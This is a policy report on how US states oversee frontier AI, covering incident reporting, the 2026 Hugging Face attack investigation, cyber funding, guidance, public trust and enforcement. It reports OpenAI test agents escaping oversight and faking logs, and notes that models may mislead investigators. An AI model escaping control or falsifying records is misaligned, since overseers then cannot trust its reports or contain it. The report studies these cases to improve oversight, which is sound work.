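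In November, ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify* still described the method of triage as one of California's open design choices (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has thought closely about the problem.

Technical assessment is harder, partly because of the amount of evidence. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that outside firms were helping the company go through billions of agent actions. No state office could read that many by hand. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack on its systems. According to Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, safety filters prevented leading commercial models from processing the data. The company had to use a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A state should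 therefore choose its analysis tools before an incident and test them on realistic attack data.

A state should consider who supplies the AI tools it uses to investigate incidents. OpenAI has offered several states up to $1 million in free use of its models for cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic offers credits and training to state and local governments. These offers could help a state with little money, but a state investigating OpenAI shouldn't depend on OpenAI's model to find the evidence.

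The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was useful but left out some important questions. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Lindsay told legislators that OpenAI did not want to "mark our own homework", but the company decided which questions the reviewers could ask. A state that could set the scope of such a review would add real protection. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which may cover some of what the researchers left out.

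In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are agreed standards for reporting AI incidents and analysing them afterwards. They add that some models have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. The faked logs in OpenAI's tests suggest that investigators should collect records from the networks and servers a model used, which are harder for it to alter, instead of relying on the model's own account.

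### Warning, containment and follow-up

Once officials understand an incident, they have to decide whom to tell. Under California's statute, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The statute does not list other states, local governments or private companies as recipients. Before sending a report, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

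The public can't get the reports through a records request. Even the versions that reach legislators may have parts blacked out as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Some secrecy is sensible, since companies may say more in confidence and a detailed report could help an attacker. But an ambulance service in Ohio needs to know only what an intrusion looks like and which passwords to change. Cal OES could put that in its own alert without naming the developer, and should settle with its lawyers beforehand whether the law allows it.

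In the summer cases, companies gave most of the warnings themselves. Anthropic told the three affected organisations. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and it shared lessons on safe testing with the federal government's CAISI and its British counterpart. Publicity about OpenAI's case also helped by prompting Anthropic to search its logs. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Anthropic might not have known to look. A state that receives such a report should alert other developers to the type of failure, even if it keeps the details secret.

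Containment is mainly up to the developer, which can stop the test, disable the model or cut its connections. The owner of the affected system also has to close the route the model used to get in and check what it left behind. A state can help by lending responders to a local government or keeping an emergency service running by other means. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks told the hearing that several states arrange incident response teams in advance, so that a county or water utility can call for help immediately. His company sells security services, but states can do this without buying from any particular firm.

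Nobody can contain an open-weight model in the same way, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Matias and Zhang point to a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm that adapted as it spread. Contacting the developer would do little to stop such a threat, so officials would have to find infected machines and help their owners isolate them.

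California's reporting rule placed no duty on OpenAI that the state could enforce in July, but the state could still usefully warn its agencies, offer the victim help, ask the company to preserve evidence, and ask every other frontier developer to check for similar incidents. By 10 August, Cal OES had briefed developers on their reporting duties and was coordinating with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than seven months after the law took effect, Snow said that the office was still establishing standard operating procedures for AI incidents.

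A state needs an incident's full history to follow up on it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public. California lets developers amend their reports when they learn more, but doesn't require them to. A state should ask for a final report within a fixed time, covering any earlier incidents with the same cause, and then for test results that show the fix works.

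### What has reached California's office

The number of incident reports that developers have filed with Cal OES is not public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the reporting portal had received any. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He did not give a number, so there may have been some reports. He said the summer's cases had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report.

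Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A low number of incident reports couldn't settle that, but the risk summaries sent through the same portal would be more informative because they are due even if nothing goes wrong. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. If five large developers kept to the default schedule and had assessments to summarise each quarter, the office should have received 15 summaries by the end of September 2026. If it had received only two, officials could contact the developers whose summaries were missing.

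Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. By law, the report must contain only anonymised and combined information. Cal OES could make it useful without revealing trade secrets by including the number of reports from developers and from the public, how many qualified, how long each went unread, and how often the office warned anyone else.

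### The cyber handover of 2025

Cybersecurity provides the closest real test of devolved incident response. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which argued that state and local governments should take a larger role in preparing for disasters, including cyberattacks. The order directed federal officials to revise national policy, but it did not provide new funding to the states or assess whether they were ready.

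That same month, CISA cut $10 million from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), about half of its budget. The remaining federal funding ended in September. According to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), more than 18,500 government bodies had used the center for free. If $10 million was half its budget, the center had cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $1,100 for each body.

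MS-ISAC's parent organisation, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, agreed to keep its services going at a cost of about $1 million a month, and MS-ISAC moved to paid membership. Single agencies and groups of organisations can join. A state can also buy a membership that covers every level of government within its borders, and sixteen states have done so. California is one of them, Snow told the hearing, and it offers local bodies free checks for weaknesses that attackers can see from the internet.

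This arrangement favours places whose state government is able and willing to pay. A small water district in one of the other 34 states has to find the money itself, join with its neighbours or go without. It may well be the kind of organisation that most needs warnings. California alone has more than 1,300 water districts, and some are very small.

A warning network also becomes less useful to its remaining members when others leave. When one MS-ISAC member encounters a threat, the network alerts the rest. If half the members left, each remaining member would have about half as many others to warn it, and the number of pairs that could warn each other would fall to about a quarter. The real loss may be smaller, since a widespread attack will usually hit several members and one sighting is enough for an alert.

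CISA replied in September 2025 that it was switching to supporting state and local governments directly, through grants, free tools and its own cybersecurity experts. Direct support could replace some of what MS-ISAC did, such as scanning for weaknesses. It will replace MS-ISAC's warnings only if local governments report attacks to CISA and CISA quickly shares what it learns.

The grants were a weak part of that offer. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. A state can buy equipment with money on that timetable but would struggle to hire an analyst. The rules for the 2025 grants also barred recipients from spending them on MS-ISAC membership, so local governments couldn't use the remaining federal money to pay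 for a service that had lost its own federal funding.

### What the handover measured, and what it didn't

The documented loss of federal money, new fees and uneven take-up of statewide memberships show that access became less equal, at least formally. It is unclear how many of the original 18,500 bodies still receive alerts, because some in the other 34 states will have joined on their own.

The effect on attacks is much less certain. Carlos Kizzee, an MS-ISAC executive, said that stopping its services when the federal money ended would have harmed many governments. That is plausible, but the services didn't stop, so the claim is untested, and his organisation now sells memberships. He also said the change had helped the center tailor its services to members, which may be true for those who stayed.

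In late July 2026, attackers broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night, and similar intrusions occurred across seven states. The warning center's funding cut had taken full effect ten months earlier, but the intrusions might have happened even with full funding. Guru told the hearing that the equipment was directly reachable from the internet and lacked basic protections. Measuring the cut's effect would require comparing how quickly similar water systems received and acted on alerts before and after it, in states with and without a statewide membership. Even that comparison could be misleading, because states that buy memberships may be better prepared anyway.

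The handover is good evidence that a government can transfer responsibility faster than it can replace a shared service, but it doesn't show how much damage the transfer caused.

### How AI incidents differ

In an ordinary cyberattack, the victim holds much of the evidence and the attacker is hiding. After the summer 2026 incidents, the AI companies held most of the evidence about why their models acted as they did, and these companies were identifiable and could answer questions. A state with the legal power to obtain their records therefore has an advantage it rarely has against a foreign criminal group. Without that power, even a state with a good cyber team depends on the company's goodwill.

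The remedy is different too, because a developer that controls access to its model can change it for every user at once, while a flaw in common software may need thousands of owners to install a patch, and a utility may have to shut down equipment to do it. One competent national or joint office could press the developer for that change on behalf of all fifty states. Open-weight models lack this advantage, so the response to them looks much more like ordinary cybersecurity.

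It can also be hard to tell which kind of incident has happened. At the August hearing, Guru said there was no known use of AI in the Minnesota water intrusions. Gleason, discussing the same intrusions, cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models to plan and develop attacks on such control systems. McClellan thought it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model. A local official who sees only a failed pump or a strange login therefore has no reason to call an AI office.

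States should connect AI incident response to their existing cyber and emergency teams. Local staff should report any serious intrusion through the channel they already know, and someone at the state level should check for signs of AI involvement. California is well placed to do this because its AI reporting portal belongs to the same cybersecurity center that works with local governments. New York will send AI reports to its financial regulator, so the state will need a quick way to compare them with what its cyber responders are seeing.

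## Giving guidance and making use of local trust

Staff at a water district will tell an AI office about a strange login only if they know that AI might be involved and whom to call. Guidance can teach them this, and it is the oversight duty a small state is most likely to do well. The evidence is mixed for the claim, common among supporters of state control, that residents listen more readily to their own state than to the federal government.

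### Guidance for three audiences

Guidance for developers explains how officials will interpret a vague legal duty. Whoever writes it has to know what the product can do, to avoid setting a standard that every company already meets or one that invites lawsuits because no company can meet it. A small state can interpret its own statute, but it will usually have to borrow the technical content of its guidance from others.

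School districts and dental practices have more practical questions, such as whether staff may put pupils' or patients' records into a chatbot, what to ask the vendor, and when a person must check the output. The answers depend on state law and on how the work gets done, and state officials already know both fairly well. In a state with twenty school districts, one official can phone every superintendent and find out within a week whether anyone read the guidance.

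The public mostly needs short warnings that explain, for example, how to recognise a cloned voice asking for money and where to complain about it. Whoever writes them needs recent complaints, plain language and good translators more than an engineer. A small state can do nearly all of this work itself.

Guidance for buyers can also influence developers. Sanders (2026) points out in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that states administer Medicaid, which pays for about a fifth of national health spending, and that state education departments and school boards control access to classrooms. If a state advises its hospitals to demand certain test results before buying a diagnostic tool, vendors have a reason to produce those results. Sanders, who runs a nonprofit that promotes state work on AI safety, also expects companies to pay attention to officials' speeches and letters.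 Companies seem more likely to do so when the official controls a contract.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees and analysed the published reports from 18 of them. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific. These committees mainly advise policymakers, so a health department might still write a good public warning. But an official who relies on the risk section of the state's AI report won't have much specific advice to give a school principal.

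### Defining "reasonable measures"

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Operators must have protocols for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to DLA Piper (2025).

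They must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit material in conversations with minors. Curl (2025) explains in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that what counts as reasonable often depends on what the industry already does. A company then has little legal incentive to do better than its competitors unless officials say what they expect.

The officials first need to find out who has the authority to interpret the phrase. Curl, who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, suggests the Office of Suicide Prevention and thinks courts would give its guidance extra weight. But an office that receives companies' reports doesn't automatically have the power to define those companies' duties. Without that power it could still publish advice, perhaps jointly with the attorney general, though a court would be free to disagree. A binding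 definition needs a regulation or a new law. California's privacy agency used regulation in September 2025, when it finalised rules defining which automated decisions count as "significant", according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

The next step is to test how well current products work. Technical staff could set up accounts for fictional 14-year-olds and run the same prompts on each major chatbot, including prompts meant to bypass its filters. Curl notes that the office may have to hire technologists for this kind of work.

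Officials then have to choose a standard, and they can't do that from test results alone. Suppose minors have 100,000 conversations with a chatbot, 1,000 of which include a request for explicit material. A loose filter misses 10% of those requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other conversations, while a strict filter misses 2% and wrongly blocks 4%.

| Filter | Explicit requests missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
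|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 990 |
| Strict | 20 | 3,960 |

The strict filter stops 80 more harmful conversations and blocks 2,970 more harmless ones, about 37 for each additional harmful one it stops. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the loose filter, because blocked users get annoyed, while a minor who asked for explicit material is unlikely to complain about receiving it. Curl therefore wants guidance to favour strict filters. He is probably right about the incentive, but some of the harmless conversations blocked could involve teenagers asking about contraception or describing abuse. Officials should set a separate limit on how many conversations of this kind a filter may block.

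Finally, officials should publish a draft of the guidance, ask companies, doctors and parents to point out mistakes, and issue a dated version with examples of measures that pass and fail. They should also review it regularly. Curl suggests that, under a different California law on labelling AI-generated content, the attorney general periodically assess new techniques and give companies perhaps 12 to 18 months to adopt those that have become feasible. Another state with a similar law could reuse California's tests and spend its time on the wording.

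### When a borrowed standard changes

A state can also cite a standard that someone else maintains, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Two candidates are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Texas does something similar in its 2025 AI law, which gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework.

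A state that cites the "most recent version" of a federal framework keeps its rule current, but a federal agency can then change state policy without a vote in the state. Courts in some states treat that as an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, so a state that automatically follows the latest edition could end up with rules its legislature never considered. Citing a dated edition prevents this, but the rule becomes outdated.

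A federal agency can also withdraw its guidance, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did with its material on AI in hiring. A state guide for employers that relied on a link to that material would have suddenly lost that content.

States have already had this problem with vaccines. Many had tied pharmacists' powers or insurers' duties to the recommendations of the federal Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all its members, and the new committee began to change its advice. California responded in September with AB 144, which made the committee's recommendations as of 1 January 2025 the baseline and let the state health department modify them.

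An AI guide could include the same protection from the start by citing a dated edition of the standard, naming the official who decides whether to adopt a revision, and specifying what applies if the standard disappears. The state should also keep a public copy of the standard. This is easy with NIST's documents, which are free. But ISO sells its standards, so a state would need permission to post one, and a five-person company may not want to buy it.

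### The argument from local trust

Sanders writes that when trouble comes, people turn first to state and local officials for guidance and reassurance. To make that an argument for state AI oversight, its supporters need four claims to be true:

1. People trust nearer levels of government more.
2. Because of that trust, they are more likely to report harm and follow advice.
3. This also happens when the subject is AI.
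4. The extra cooperation is worth more than the expertise a state lacks.

### Trust by level of government

*Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 67% of Americans told Gallup they trusted their local government and 55% their state government. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the federal government's handling of domestic and international problems was at record lows. A year earlier, 38% had trusted the federal government to handle domestic problems.

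Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* gives party figures for September 2025:

| Trust in | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 65% | 79% | 61% | 62% |
| State government | 59% | 68% | 62% | 53% |

The six-point party gap in trust in state government is much smaller than the gap for the federal executive branch, which 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted. But as Gallup explains, Republican-led and Democratic-led states largely cancel each other out in a national average. Democrats in Texas probably trust their state government much less than Democrats in California do, though Gallup's samples are too small to check this. A state therefore can't assume that its political minority will welcome its advice.

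These figures also don't directly measure trust in governments to oversee AI. Gallup asked whether people trusted their state to handle state problems and their local government to handle local ones. Someone may trust the county to clear snow without having a view on whether it could assess a chatbot. And the new AI duties belong mostly to states, which people trust less than local governments.

Governments closer to home have a smaller lead in trust when people are asked about the information they get from each level. The table, from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), shows the share of adults who have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what each level of government tells them about government.

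| Source of information | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State government | 19% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| Federal agencies | 14% | 13% | 18% | 11% |

States were no more trusted than federal agencies in 2024, and they regained a lead in 2026 only because trust in federal agencies fell. Even then, 48% of adults had little or no trust in information from their state.

Trust in federal agencies also depends on who is president. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from these agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A state's advantage in trust among some of its residents could therefore disappear after the next presidential election, so it is a poor basis for a permanent division of duties.

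### Whether trust changes behaviour

People who trust an agency may follow its advice because of that trust or because they already agreed with the advice. Experiments can separate these two explanations by randomly varying who delivers a message.

A large experiment in the Indian state of West Bengal in 2020 tested messages about COVID-19. The economist Abhijit Banerjee, a Nobel laureate from the state, recorded short videos asking people to report symptoms to their local health worker. He and his colleagues texted links to the videos to about 25 million people, while a comparison group of about three million received a message pointing them to government information. Reports of symptoms to health workers roughly doubled in the areas that got the videos.

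This is encouraging for AI oversight, which also depends on people reporting problems. But the comparison message differed in content as well as messenger. Banerjee is also famous as well as local, so a county official reading the same script might have had less effect.

A trusted messenger doesn't have to be local, either. In October 2021, Bradley Larsen and colleagues spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine in Fox News interviews. They ran the advertisements in randomly chosen American counties and estimated that the campaign led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations. Trump was a national politician, and he probably persuaded people because they shared his politics. Neither experiment tested the local trust argument directly, because neither compared a state agency with a federal one giving identical advice.

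Harms from AI can be harder to report because people may not notice them. If an algorithm rejects a tenant's application and the letter mentions only a "screening process", the tenant may not complain, even if they trust the attorney general completely.

### Whom people want to regulate AI

When pollsters ask directly who should lead on regulating AI, few people choose the states. In early 2026, 52% of adults chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% were not sure, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for the states was 15% among both Democrats and Republicans and 21% among independents, although the survey included only 115 independents.

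A May 2025 poll seems to point the other way. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that 53% of likely voters had more faith in leaders close to home than in "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI well. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter regulation, and its digest draws on many polls with different wording. "Politicians in Congress" is an unflattering description, and the poll also asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which nearly three in five opposed.

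These results are compatible, because someone can want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop the states from acting. In a November 2025 poll that Public Citizen also cites, 57% opposed using a defence bill to block state AI regulation and 19% supported it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters also think the Trump administration and Congress are not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Yet 77% told Fox News that the government's need to address AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). People seem to want a better national regulator more than they want a separate regulator in each state.

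By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the federal government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP of* (2026).

In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry were the most popular choice, at 48%. A new federal agency got 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. A state could use this trust in experts by having outside specialists review its guidance and putting their names on it.

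People might come to trust states more with AI safety oversight if states do it for long enough. Americans trust state and local officials the most to run elections and national politicians the least, according to States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections* (2026). But states have run elections for more than two centuries and many voters have met a poll worker, while hardly anyone has met a state AI official.

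### When people follow bad advice

Trust is useful only when the advice is good. Suppose a federal agency gets 95% of its AI warnings right but only 40% of people follow them. A state persuades 60% to follow its warnings, but gets only 70% of them right. Assume that good advice helps everyone who follows it and bad advice harms everyone who follows it by the same amount. On average, a warning that reaches 1,000 people has these effects:

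| Source | People helped | People harmed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | 380 | 20 | 360 |
| State, using its own analysis | 420 | 180 | 240 |
| State, using the federal analysis | 570 | 30 | 540 |

The state helps more people than the federal agency, but its mistakes do nine times as much harm, partly because more people believe it. It does best when it issues guidance in its own name but relies on someone else's expertise. The numbers are invented. A state might also be more accurate than the federal agency on a local matter, such as a scam aimed at applicants for a state benefit. For a warning about a frontier model's behaviour, it is reasonable to assume that federal testers know more as long as they have better access to the model.

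### What happened with vaccine advice

Public health officials have dealt with this problem for much longer. In a 2021 poll by Harvard's school of public health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, more adults had high trust in the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (52%) than in their local health department (44%) or their state's (41%).

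Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues asked 4,208 adults in February 2022 why they trusted these agencies. People with a great deal of trust in federal agencies more often mentioned scientific expertise. When explaining trust in state and local agencies, respondents put more emphasis on hard work, compassionate policies and direct services. Lower trust was mainly associated with a belief that recommendations were inconsistent or politically influenced. Local trust may therefore help an agency that answers the phone and solves problems more than one that issues technical judgments.

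The CDC has since lost its advantage on vaccines. In summer 2026, 62% of adults told AP-NORC they had little or no trust in federal information about vaccine recommendations and safety. The figure was about six in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, according to Fortune (2026). Their reasons may differ, since some could think federal advice has become too hostile to vaccines and others that it is still too favourable.

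Several states started giving their own advice. California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance on 3 September 2025, and Hawaii soon joined. The alliance published joint recommendations two weeks later, drawing on medical bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. A group of northeastern states and New York City announced a looser partnership, the Northeast Public Health Collaborative, whose members share expertise but can each set their own policy.

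In December 2025, the federal advisory committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. If the mother had tested negative, the parents would decide with a doctor, and the committee suggested that those who declined the birth dose wait at least two months. The West Coast alliance continued to recommend vaccinating all newborns within 24 hours. A new mother in Portland could therefore get different advice from Oregon and the CDC.

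Officials in the western states' alliance and Florida's surgeon general both had an audience because they were close to the public, but only the alliance was following the medical consensus. The main medical societies backed its advice, so its claim to accuracy rested on their expertise rather than on its closeness to the public. On the day the western states announced the alliance, Florida's surgeon general, who is just as close to Floridians, said he wanted to end all of the state's vaccine mandates, including those for schoolchildren.

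It is hard to tell whether the alliances persuaded anyone. Higher vaccination rates in their member states would not show that they did, because many of those states already had high rates. A fair test would compare changes in vaccination rates in similar counties on either side of an alliance border, before and after the advice diverged. Some parents may also have responded to the disagreement by ignoring everyone, which would fit SteelFisher and colleagues' finding on inconsistent recommendations.

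States that want to issue joint AI warnings would find it harder to choose an expert body to follow. No AI body has both thousands of practising members and decades of evidence on the same products, as the paediatricians do. A model can also change within weeks. If state and federal advice on a model differ, the state should put the disagreement at the top of its guidance, explain what evidence each side relies on, and say what would lead it to change its advice.

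### Measuring local trust

A state that relies on local trust should check that it is getting something for it. General opinion polls won't help much, because people can approve of an office they would never call. These measures are closer to what matters:

| Measure | Sign that local trust is working | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI complaints per 100,000 residents | They rise more than in a similar state after an outreach campaign | More harm, or a story in the news |
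| Complaints with enough detail to investigate | The share rises | A better form |
| Advice followed by local agencies | More schools turn on a setting that the guidance recommended | The vendor changed the default |
| Response by party | Supporters of both parties act on the same warning | Only people already interested in AI saw it |

A randomised test would be the best way to measure whether people respond more to a warning from their state or from a federal agency. When the two issue a warning together, the state can honestly put either name in the subject line. It could send one version to a random half of a mailing list and the other to the rest, then count how many people in each half change the setting as recommended or report a problem. If 2% act on the federal version and 3% on the state's, the state would need about 3,800 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the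 difference, which is feasible even for Wyoming.

The state should also track what happens after it makes a mistake. If 5,000 people followed a warning that turned out to be wrong, officials need to know how many saw the correction and how many acted on it.

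## Investigating companies and enforcing the rules

Some companies will ignore even the clearest guidance, and a state then has to find out what they did and prove it. California has begun doing this over the Hugging Face attack. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Hugging Face had announced the attack exactly four months earlier.

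### From complaint to appeal

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to prompt an investigation.

The OpenAI case was unusually easy to start because the victim noticed the attack and OpenAI admitted its part. If a developer skips a test it promised to run and no one outside the company is harmed, officials may learn of it only from an employee. A state without experts will also need that employee to explain why the test mattered.

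The state then demands evidence. At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama had announced its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), although it has no frontier AI law.

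A state also needs to know what to ask for. In this case, a good subpoena would cover the safety framework in force at the time, the test plan, the list of safeguards that staff had switched off, every automatic alert, and the messages in which staff discussed those alerts. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. A court can order a company to comply, but the state first has to identify what is missing. Without a technologist, it must rely mostly on the company's own list of its records.

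Next, someone has to interpret the records. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

METR's investigation also used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free. At that price, the computing for one short investigation would take almost a fifth of the yearly budget that California's governor proposed for the Department of Justice's work on SB 53. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

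A state that can't afford this could accept OpenAI's own account, hire a contractor that may also want work from OpenAI, or ask California for its findings. Using California's findings is the cheapest option, but California may be unwilling or unable to share evidence during its own case.

Different laws require the state to prove different things. According to a California Legislature analysis, a large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement that the law prohibits, or fails to follow its own safety framework. A lawyer can prove that a document is missing without technical help.

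Proving that a company broke its framework is harder, and the difficulty depends on how the company worded it. If the company promised that an engineer would review every alert within an hour, investigators can probably tell from the logs whether that happened. If it promised "appropriate monitoring", the state needs an expert witness to explain what competent developers do, and the company will call its own expert to dispute this. Developers have a good reason, then, to keep their frameworks vague.

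The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Officials can prove the assurance from OpenAI's published statements, but to prove the second allegation they need someone who can read the monitoring records and explain what a competent engineer would have concluded from them.

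If the state wins, the judge sets the penalty and may order the company to change its practices. Either side can appeal. Appeal courts mostly work from the trial record, so a state that couldn't afford a good expert at trial usually can't add expert testimony later. A developer can also argue that the law itself is unconstitutional, and the federal Justice Department might support the developer, as it supported xAI in Colorado. The model at issue may be obsolete by the time the courts finish.

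The two sides may well settle before then. A state without experts will have trouble judging whether a company's proposed fix would work, so it may do better to accept terms negotiated by a state with more expertise.

### Penalties compared with revenue

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones. The European Union's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, grows with the company.

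| Developer's annual revenue | $1 million penalty as a share | $3 million penalty as a share | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | $150 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.015% | $600 million |

OpenAI was taking in roughly $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

If a developer can save $5 million by skipping a round of safety tests and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. Penalties for several violations can add up, but it isn't yet clear how a court would count violations. For example, it could treat forty unreviewed alerts as forty violations or as one.

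This may help explain why Bonta used older laws. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million. Bonta also wants an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance, and complying with them could cost OpenAI more than a fine.

A small penalty can still matter if the investigation exposes something embarrassing, or if customers and insurers react to it. But a developer that doesn't expect an investigation has little to fear from the maximum penalty in either state.

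### The enforcement record so far

By early December 2026, no state had announced a penalty or a lawsuit under the enforcement provisions of a frontier AI law. Only California's law was in force, and it was eleven months old. The public actions against frontier developers rested on other powers:

- In January, Bonta told xAI to stop the creation and distribution of fake sexual images of real people, citing criminal law and California's civil laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).
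- After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- Alabama and then California served OpenAI with subpoenas.
- In October, eight states sued OpenAI over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe.
- In November, California sued over the attack itself.

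California's investigation of OpenAI is the closest thing to a formal inquiry under SB 53. Bonta's office said it was investigating the attack and, more broadly, monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Those laws include SB 53, but the office did not announce a separate SB 53 case. The laws cited in the caption do not rule one out, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

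The lack of cases in eleven months is weak evidence about whether developers comply. The office was still building its AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argued in January that real accountability needs institutions that can investigate concerns and trace harm to particular decisions, which SB 53 alone doesn't provide.

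The complaint against OpenAI also gives some idea of the workload. It lists eight lawyers below Bonta, as many people as the governor proposed for the department's whole SB 53 team. The eight presumably have other cases too, but few small states could assign that many lawyers to one company.

A federal case might relieve states of some of this work. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports in late September suggested the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

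### Using outside auditors instead of state experts

A state that can't examine a developer itself can require the developer to hire an auditor, as Illinois will from 2028. Illinois's auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material departures, and assess its internal controls. They must also list their methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the full reports, while the public gets a summary.

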